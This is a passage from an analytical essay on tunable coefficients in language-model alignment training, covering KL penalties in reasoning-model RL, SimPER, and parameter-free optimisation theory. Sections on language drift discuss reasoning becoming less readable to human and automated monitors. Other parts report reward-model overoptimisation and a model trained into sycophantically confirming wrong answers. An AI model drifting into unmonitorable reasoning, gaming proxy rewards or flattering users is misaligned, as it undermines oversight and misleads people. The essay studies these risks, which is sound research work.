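The 48 runs may have missed SimPO's best settings because they covered only two values of β, 2.0 and 2.5. *Dr. SoW* (2024), which used SimPO, reports that training was unstable and that settings were searched separately for each dataset, with β between 10 and 18. It also found that the ratio of γ to β had little effect, whereas Xiao and colleagues found that results were very sensitive to γ.

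The learning rate remains even after other coefficients are removed. *SimPO* reports that the best learning rate differs between preference methods and that the choice greatly affects benchmark scores.

SimPER also keeps length normalisation, the division by an answer's number of tokens. When Xiao and colleagues removed it, Mistral-7B-Base's score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, fell from 15.8% to 1.7%. Llama3-8B-Base's score fell only from 41.8% to 36.3%. The scores probably fell because whole answers have tiny probabilities. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.5, the whole answer's probability is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, so a loss without normalisation would barely respond to it. The paper's main theorem, that SimPER approximately minimises a standard distance between the model's answers and the chosen ones, is about the version without normalisation.

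There is little evidence on safety. Xiao and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. GPT-4 preferred the SimPER-trained model's answers to the dataset's chosen answers about 60% of the time, a higher rate than for DPO or SimPO. But GPT-4 had to pick the answer that was "more helpful and harmless", so a model could score higher by being more helpful without being any safer.

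### Reinforcement learning without a KL term

Developers often train reasoning models on problems where a program can check the final answer and reward a correct one. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and two universities, argues that a reasoning model can move far from its starting point during training, so a penalty on that movement (a KL term) is unnecessary. This explains why the penalty might hinder training, but not why it is safe to remove. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives more practical reasons: KL terms slowed training, used computation and added numbers to tune. *UloRL* (2025) later followed *DAPO* in removing the term.

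Both projects started from Qwen2.5-32B, which DeepSeek had used for a comparable run. On AIME 2024, a US maths competition for school students, DeepSeek's run scored 47%. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 48.1% with a tenth as many training steps, and DAPO scored 50% with half as many. The competition has only 30 problems, so these scores are close to equal and the main gain was faster training. Both projects also differed from DeepSeek's run in ways other than the KL term. In its breakdown of results, DAPO attributes the rise from 30% to 50% to five other changes.

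Hu and colleagues tested the KL term more directly by training their 7-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty in the reward, with a KL term in the loss, and with neither. The model with neither trained most stably and had the best average score on three benchmarks. A weaker KL term might have hurt performance less. In the earlier school maths experiment with a rule-based checker, the penalty made almost no difference to accuracy. Removing the KL term therefore seems to either improve performance or barely affect it when a program checks the answers.

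Wang and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty, but used scores from a learned reward model. At its best point, ordinary GRPO had gained 2.80 points of proxy reward but only 1.27 points of gold reward. Their regret-based method did better, but it also has hand-set numbers: a budget for errors in the reward model, a temperature, and a coefficient that raises the budget as the policy drifts. The method measures this drift by KL divergence, so it removes KL from the objective but still needs a coefficient for it.

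### What still limits the model

Without a KL term, other hand-set numbers determine how far the model moves:

| Setting | DAPO | Open-Reasoner-Zero (32B) |
|---|---|---|
| Clip range | 0.2 for decreases, 0.28 for increases | 0.2 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000001, then down to 0.0000003 |
| Training steps | Half as many as DeepSeek's run | 1,100, then 100 on hard problems |
| Length penalty | Starts at 16,384 tokens | None |

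The clip range limits how much each round of training can change a token's probability, but it doesn't limit the total change. Under DAPO's upper limit, one round can raise the probability by roughly 28%, so 28 rounds can raise it a thousandfold.

In Open-Reasoner-Zero, the clip probably has no effect on the policy. It compares the current model with the model that generated the answers, and training updates the policy only once per batch, when the two are still identical. The remaining choices are the learning rate, the number of steps and which checkpoint to keep.

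DAPO also added a length penalty, which trades length against correctness. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one −1, while the penalty grows from zero at 16,384 tokens to 1 point at 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns only 0.5 points. Dropping the KL term meant developers no longer had to tune β, but the length penalty and the split clip range left DAPO with more hand-set numbers than GRPO, the method it modified.

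### Does the reasoning stay readable?

*DAPO* and Hu and colleagues measured skills such as maths, so we can't tell from their results whether the KL term had protected safe behaviour. Removing it could, for example, make a model's reasoning less readable, and people and monitoring programs check that reasoning for signs of bad intent.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study how reasoning departs from ordinary language. They define language drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's, counting both the reasoning and the final answer. They prove that:

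- reinforcement learning on final answers alone sets no upper limit on drift
- supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate fixed examples, does set a finite limit
- whatever limit developers put on drift, a looser limit would allow a higher maximum reward.

The proofs assume that texts have a maximum length and that every possible text has a nonzero probability in human language. They also count any series of models as a training run if its average reward never falls. The proof that drift has no limit constructs such a series, in which the models move towards writing the least human-like reasoning possible, followed by the right answer. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the reward permits drift without causing it, and a real training algorithm might never produce this series.

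The conflict between drift and reward can also be very mild. Suppose people answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly the same reasoning but is right 99% of the time. Its drift is 0.14 nats. At 99.9% accuracy the drift is 0.37 nats, and it grows without limit only as accuracy approaches 100%.

Even this depends on the direction of the divergence. Sullivan and Koller measure it from human language to the model, which makes it infinite if the model never gives an answer that people sometimes give. The usual KL penalty is measured the other way, from the model to the reference, so a model that is always right is only about 0.11 nats from the people in this example.

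Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that, on a problem that people usually get wrong, a model that wrote human-like wrong reasoning and then gave the right answer would be using the words with a different meaning. They haven't yet tested the trade-off between drift and reward in experiments.

Their experiments instead compare DAPO with supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K, running each method five times on each of three small models. To measure readability, they cut the reasoning at ten points and had three other small models guess the final answer from each fragment, without seeing the question. In the table, a negative readability gap means the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. For accuracy before training, a problem counts as solved if either the first or the last answer was right, because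 the untrained models often kept writing after they had answered.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning | Readability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The gaps were similar when Sullivan and Koller compared equally accurate checkpoints. Their explanation is that Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, while Llama and Gemma had to learn something new. For Llama and Gemma, models from separate reinforcement-learning runs also had more trouble following each other's reasoning than fine-tuned models did, so a model with the same training may be a poor monitor.

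Three models are too few to establish that unfamiliar tasks cause drift. The fine-tuned models had also been trained on written solutions, which probably made their reasoning easier to follow. Most importantly, none of the runs used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so the experiment can't show how much drift the penalty would have prevented.

A KL term doesn't guarantee readable reasoning either. Hu and colleagues note that DeepSeek used KL regularisation for its R1 models, yet R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese while reasoning. Sullivan and Koller report that a penalty aimed specifically at language made the reasoning more readable but reduced performance. This result is more direct evidence of a trade-off than the theorem, although it concerns a different penalty.

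### A KL penalty on examples of good behaviour

*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that a KL penalty can improve safety. It compared seven methods of fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. Such training tends to make a model's answers harmful on unrelated subjects too. The aim was to confine the harmful behaviour to medicine, as a test case for behaviour that is useful in one context but dangerous in others. Each method could use about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to do this.

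Mixing these examples into the training data slightly reduced good behaviour outside medicine. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned the medical task less well. A KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs, ahead of more elaborate methods that constrained the model's internal representations or limited how its weights could change. Azarbal and colleagues add that separate work on the same medical data also found a KL penalty more effective than mixing.

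Unlike the penalty that developers of reasoning models dropped, this one applies only to the examples of good behaviour, so the model can still change its answers to medical questions. Those developers could likewise try applying a KL penalty to prompts that test safe behaviour but not to maths problems. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, however, so they don't show whether this would work in reinforcement learning.

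In a second test, the team trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. Every answer that users proposed in the training data was correct, so the model learned to agree with users and began to confirm wrong answers too. To counter this, the team had examples that corrected users about capital cities.

Gradient projection, which has no obvious coefficient, gave the best result here. Before each update, it removes the part of the change that lies along the gradient for the good examples. If the original change were (3, 4) and the good examples' gradient pointed along the first axis, the update would be (0, 4). For small steps, this leaves performance on the good examples roughly unchanged.

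Each method was run only six times, so the margins of error were wide. Corrections about capital cities also didn't stop the model from confirming wrong divisors. Gradient projection produced a single balance between skill and sycophancy, whereas changing the KL coefficient produced a range, so a developer who found the projected model too sycophantic would have no coefficient to raise to make it less so.

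## Is a preference for parameter-free mechanisms good research taste?

Research taste is a researcher's sense of which ideas are worth pursuing before the evidence is in. Someone who dislikes tunable numbers would have backed SimPER over SimPO, and would mostly have been right. But the same preference might have led them to drop the KL penalty when a small language model was judging maths answers. In that setting, training without the penalty ruined the policy.

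### Who has stated the preference?

The clearest statement comes from data mining, the search for patterns in large datasets. Keogh, Lonardi and Ratanamahatana (2004), in *Towards Parameter-Free Data Mining*, write that algorithms should have "as few parameters as possible, ideally none". They argue that parameters let researchers impose their expectations on the data. Their own method compares two files using an ordinary compression program:

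dissimilarity = compressed size of both files joined together / sum of their separate compressed sizes

If two files compress to 50 kilobytes each and the joined file compresses to 60, the dissimilarity is 0.6. Unrelated files score close to 1, because neither helps compress the other.

The method still requires choosing a compression program and a data format. Keogh and colleagues' rule is to use whichever program compresses the data most. The format is harder to choose. In one example, a program had converted two of three heart recordings from 8-digit to 16-digit precision, so their individual values ended in runs of zeros. The zeros could make those two recordings look alike, even though a different pair came from patients with the same heart condition. Keogh and colleagues recommend converting such data to a coarser format first, but someone still has to notice the problem.

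In optimisation, the main motive for parameter-free methods is to save work. Orabona and Cutkosky (2020), in *Parameter-free Online Optimization*, say that methods usually assume values nobody knows, so users face a long process of trial and error.

Alignment researchers seem to have rarely, if ever, stated a general preference for parameter-free mechanisms. Their complaints are more specific. Overman and Bayati object that AUP offers no principled way to choose λ, and Hu and colleagues count extra tuning among several reasons to drop the KL term. Ramirez and colleagues want to replace many coefficients with constraint levels, which are also numbers that people choose. In reinforcement learning more broadly, algorithms have gained hyperparameters over time. Adkins and colleagues count 3 in Q-learning, from 1989, and 34 in Agent57, from 2020.

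### Fitting a method to its test

A tunable number gives researchers more chances to get a good result by luck. Suppose a method has 64 settings, all equally good, and each test result has a random error of about one percentage point. If the errors are independent, the best of the 64 results will be about 2.3 points too high on average, an advantage that a rival method tested only once doesn't get.

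Keogh and colleagues describe a paper that proposed a new way to compare time series and tested 64 settings of it against dynamic time warping, an older method that allows one series to stretch to match another. Eleven settings did slightly better than the older method, so the paper declared the new one superior. But the comparison used only one value of the older method's single parameter, the maximum stretch. When Keogh and colleagues varied it on the same data, the older method was almost perfectly accurate over a wide range of values and beat all 64 settings of the new one.

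This is good evidence against uneven tuning, but weaker evidence against parameters, since the winning method also had one. Testing on data that nobody used to choose the setting would remove the advantage of a lucky choice. Removing the parameter wouldn't necessarily help, because a researcher can also try twenty parameter-free formulas and publish the best. Keogh and colleagues add that researchers who create their own dataset may discard several before finding one that suits their method.

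A method with fewer hand-set numbers can overfit more. In statistics, extra parameters are a concern because they can let a model fit the noise in its data and then predict new data badly. Those parameters are numbers the model learns, whereas a coefficient such as β usually limits what the model can learn. Setting β to zero leaves a language model with just as many learned parameters and removes a restraint on how closely they can fit the flaws in a reward model.

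### Values tuned on weaker systems

Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, argues that a proposal for a safe AI system should keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when the system's abilities change. The essay distinguishes three cases:

- Scaling up: the proposal should not depend on the system being too weak to find a way round its restrictions.
- Scaling down: it should not fail badly if the system is less capable than the designer assumed.
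- Relative scale: it should not depend on two parts of the system being equally capable, such as a part that suggests plans and a part that looks for problems in them.

Garrabrant suggests checking the first by asking what would happen if the system fully maximised its objective. The essay doesn't mention coefficients, but the check applies to them too. The delivery robot's side-effect weight of 1 worked until the robot found a plan with three times the reward, and testing only the weaker robot would not have revealed this problem.

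Removing the number doesn't guarantee that a design will pass these checks. If the robot's objective were "reward minus impact", with no written weight, it would choose the same damaging plan. A strict lexicographic ordering has nothing to tune, but it fails when scaled down. An agent with imprecise estimates of safety almost never finds an exact tie, so it ignores its task. A quantilizer has a number, but its bound on harm holds however high the proxy reward becomes.

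It is also unclear how much robustness to demand. A commenter on Garrabrant's essay doubts that even apparently scale-free properties hold beyond a few orders of magnitude. Another worries that researchers will discard useful ideas that don't scale but that others might have repaired. Garrabrant accepts that people may have to rely on systems that are not very robust, as long as they don't push those systems too far. For a tuned coefficient, that would mean recording the range of AI abilities over which it has been tested and retesting it beyond that range.

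### Relaxing a requirement without saying so

Ramirez and colleagues complain that lowering a coefficient can pass for routine tuning, and this applies well beyond chat models. Suppose a bank requires a loan classifier to treat two groups equally, and its developers lower the coefficient that penalizes unequal treatment to gain some accuracy. If they report only accuracy, nobody learns how large a gap between the groups they have allowed. If they instead state a limit on the gap, such as two percentage points, others can check and dispute it.

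This argument favours stating a required level over removing the coefficient. Without a stated level, removing the coefficient gives an auditor nothing more to check. Developers who keep a coefficient can also be accountable if they publish the required level and the measured result. A stated limit doesn't prevent every quiet change, though. A team that must keep unsafe answers below 1% could narrow its definition of "unsafe" or replace the classifier that counts them without changing the 1% limit.

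One advantage of removing a number altogether is that nobody can lower it under commercial pressure. If an agent was built without email access, a developer who later grants it has to make an obvious change to the design. Ramirez and colleagues recommend building requirements into a system this way when the problem's structure allows it. For example, if a robot arm must never exceed a certain force, the last step of its controller can cap every command. The cap is still a number, but the designer doesn't need a coefficient to weigh force against the task.

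### A decision somebody has to make

When two goods conflict, someone must decide how much of one to give up for the other, even if the formula has no coefficient. If a developer scores helpfulness and safety from 0 to 1 and adds the scores, a gain of 0.2 in helpfulness makes up for a loss of 0.2 in safety. A homework tutor for children and a tool for security researchers would then weigh the two equally, although their operators might want very different weights. The developer has chosen equal weights without having to defend them, and has also chosen what one point means on each scale.

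An adjustable number also lets an operator respond to new evidence. In the earlier example of a refusal filter, a tenfold rise in harmful requests raised one developer's best false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. The developer can make that change in minutes if the filter has an adjustable threshold, but might otherwise have to retrain the filter while the attacks continue.

Some aims, such as keeping a model close to a reference model, also have no natural limit, and even Ramirez and colleagues accept a penalty for these. Nobody wants a model to stay within 10 nats of the reference for its own sake, and the best amount of drift varied widely between experiments. Ramirez and colleagues' reasoning therefore partly supports keeping β as a coefficient, though β remains hard to choose.

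### What optimisation theory rules out

Researchers have proved limits on how far an algorithm can tune itself. In *Tuning-Free Stochastic Optimization*, Khaled and Jin (2024) call an algorithm tuning-free if it nearly matches a perfectly tuned one when the user supplies only loose lower and upper bounds on the best settings. Its error may grow only with the logarithm of the ratio between the bounds, or a power of that logarithm. If the bounds are a million times apart, the logarithm is about 14, so an error 14 times as large could be acceptable. Growth with the square root of the ratio, which would make the error 1,000 times as large, would not be.

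Whether this is possible depends on the algorithm's assumptions. The results below are for convex problems, and the baseline is tuned stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of taking small steps downhill.

| Situation | Is tuning-free optimisation possible? |
|---|---|
| Exact gradients | Yes |
| Noisy gradients, search confined to a bounded region | Yes |
| Noisy gradients, solution could be any distance away | No, in general |
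| The same, but with sufficiently well-behaved noise | Yes |

DoG, one of the successful algorithms, sets its own step size by dividing the furthest it has moved from its starting point by the square root of the sum of its squared gradients so far.

The missing knowledge need not be precise. Attia and Koren show that a method with only noisy gradients needs to know either the size of the noise or the distance to a solution, to within a factor of about √T for T steps. For 10,000 steps, a guess within a factor of 100 may be good enough.

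*The Price of Adaptivity in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Carmon and Hinder, 2024) shows that doing without parameters can worsen the error an algorithm can guarantee. It defines the "price of adaptivity" as the worst-case ratio between an algorithm's error and the best error it could guarantee if the problem's properties were known. This ratio is small if the algorithm is given a limit on the size of the gradients but not the distance to the solution. A millionfold uncertainty about the distance then multiplies the expected error by about √log(1,000,000), or 3.7, ignoring a constant factor. If the algorithm is given neither, and gradients can occasionally be enormous, the ratio can grow in direct proportion to the uncertainty, up to about √T.

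Their proof for this harder case relies on a rare event. In a simplified version, an algorithm takes 1,000 samples from one of two problems. In the first, every sample pulls it towards x = 1,000. The second is the same, except that about one sample in 1,000 pulls it towards zero so strongly that the solution is x = 0. There is a 37% chance that the algorithm draws none of these rare samples in the second problem, and then it can't distinguish the two problems. Any answer it gives will be at least 500 away from the solution to one of them.

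A program that sets a side-effect weight from observed damage faces a similar difficulty if the worst kind of damage never happens during training. This is only an analogy, and the theorems don't prove that safety weights need hand-tuning. They concern solver settings, whereas changing a safety weight changes the function to be minimised, and two people with different values may both be right to want different weights.

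### Which numbers are worth keeping?

A more useful standard than "no parameters" might be to prefer numbers that have understandable units, work over a wide range, carry over to new settings and can be checked after training. Ramirez and colleagues argue that constraint levels meet part of this standard, because they describe the desired outcome directly and so carry over more naturally between tasks and models.

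A limit of 25 collisions meets most of this standard. It doesn't have a wide usable range, nor should it, because raising the limit to 50 ought to change how the robot behaves. So a limit needs clear units and a predictable effect, while a wide usable range matters more for solver settings.

Solver settings can be harmless even when nobody understands their units. Khaled and Jin note that developers trained GPT-3, BLOOM, LLaMA and Llama 2 with the same momentum settings, which control how much each update depends on earlier ones. Carmon and Hinder describe an algorithm whose user enters a deliberately tiny guess, such as 10⁻⁸, for the distance to the solution. If the true distance is 1, changing the guess to 10⁻¹⁶ makes the error bound only about 1.4 times as large, so researchers would gain little by removing such a setting.

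β and λ do badly by this standard. Their units depend on an arbitrary reward scale, we can't check whether a trained model satisfies them, and values that work in one setting often fail in others. However, a number can meet the standard and still measure the wrong thing. In the chemical plant example, a limit in tonnes of waste would have clear units and be easy to check, but it would restrict oxygen as much as poison.

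A preference for parameter-free methods is good taste for solver settings, where a correct answer exists and the number involves no value judgment, and it is reasonable when designers can rule out a harmful action completely. It is poor taste when the number reflects a choice between goods, because removing the number hides that choice. Researchers would then do better to look for a number whose meaning people can understand and dispute.

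### Comparing a high peak with a wide plateau

A sweep can show whether a coefficient works over a wide range of values. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends plotting performance against the value. If the curve is fairly flat, choosing a value will be easy, but if performance changes a lot within a narrow range, it may be hard. The plot can mislead if the tested range is too narrow to include the best value.

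Adkins and colleagues extend this to several environments. They measure sensitivity as the average score with tuning done separately for each environment, minus the best average score with one shared setting. Raw scores can't be averaged because a good score in one environment may be hundreds of times larger than in another, so they rescale each environment's scores to make the 5th percentile of all results 0 and the 95th 1.

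Suppose two invented methods each have one coefficient, and researchers test five values in two environments, A and B. The rescaled scores are:

| Coefficient | Peaked method, A | Peaked method, B | Flat method, A | Flat method, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

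With separate tuning, the peaked method scores 0.95 in both environments and the flat method scores 0.82, so the peaked method would look better in a paper that reported only tuned results. But the peaked method's best shared setting is 10, which averages 0.675, so its sensitivity is 0.275. The flat method averages 0.80 at either 1 or 10, so its sensitivity is 0.02. A developer should choose the peaked method if they can tune it for each new environment, and the flat method otherwise.

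Adkins and colleagues plot tuned performance against sensitivity. Moving from the flat method to the peaked one adds 0.13 to performance and 0.255 to sensitivity, so the shared-setting score falls by 0.125. In their experiments with PPO, one common form of rescaling raised performance more than sensitivity, and so also improved the shared-setting score. Two other forms raised sensitivity more than performance, so their gains depended on separate tuning.

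The measure depends on the choice of environments. Adding two easy ones in which every setting of the peaked method scored 0.9 would halve its sensitivity, to about 0.14, without making it any easier to use in A or B. The measure also depends on the spacing of the sweep, since a value of 3, which these researchers didn't try, might suit both environments. Sensitivity also doesn't measure how many hyperparameters need tuning, so Adkins and colleagues also measure the smallest number that a user must retune in each environment to reach 95% of fully tuned performance. A method with twenty hyperparameters may need only one retuned, so the number of hyperparameters is a poor guide to how much work a method takes.

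A low sensitivity score doesn't show that a safety method works. A robot that never moves has zero sensitivity because it gets the same result at every setting. Developers should also report the worst environment as well as the average, because an average can hide a dangerous failure. At its best shared setting, the peaked method scores 0.95 in one environment but only 0.40 in the other. Developers also need to measure the harm itself, because a sweep of β scored only by proxy reward might show a wide plateau while the model's real behaviour got steadily worse.
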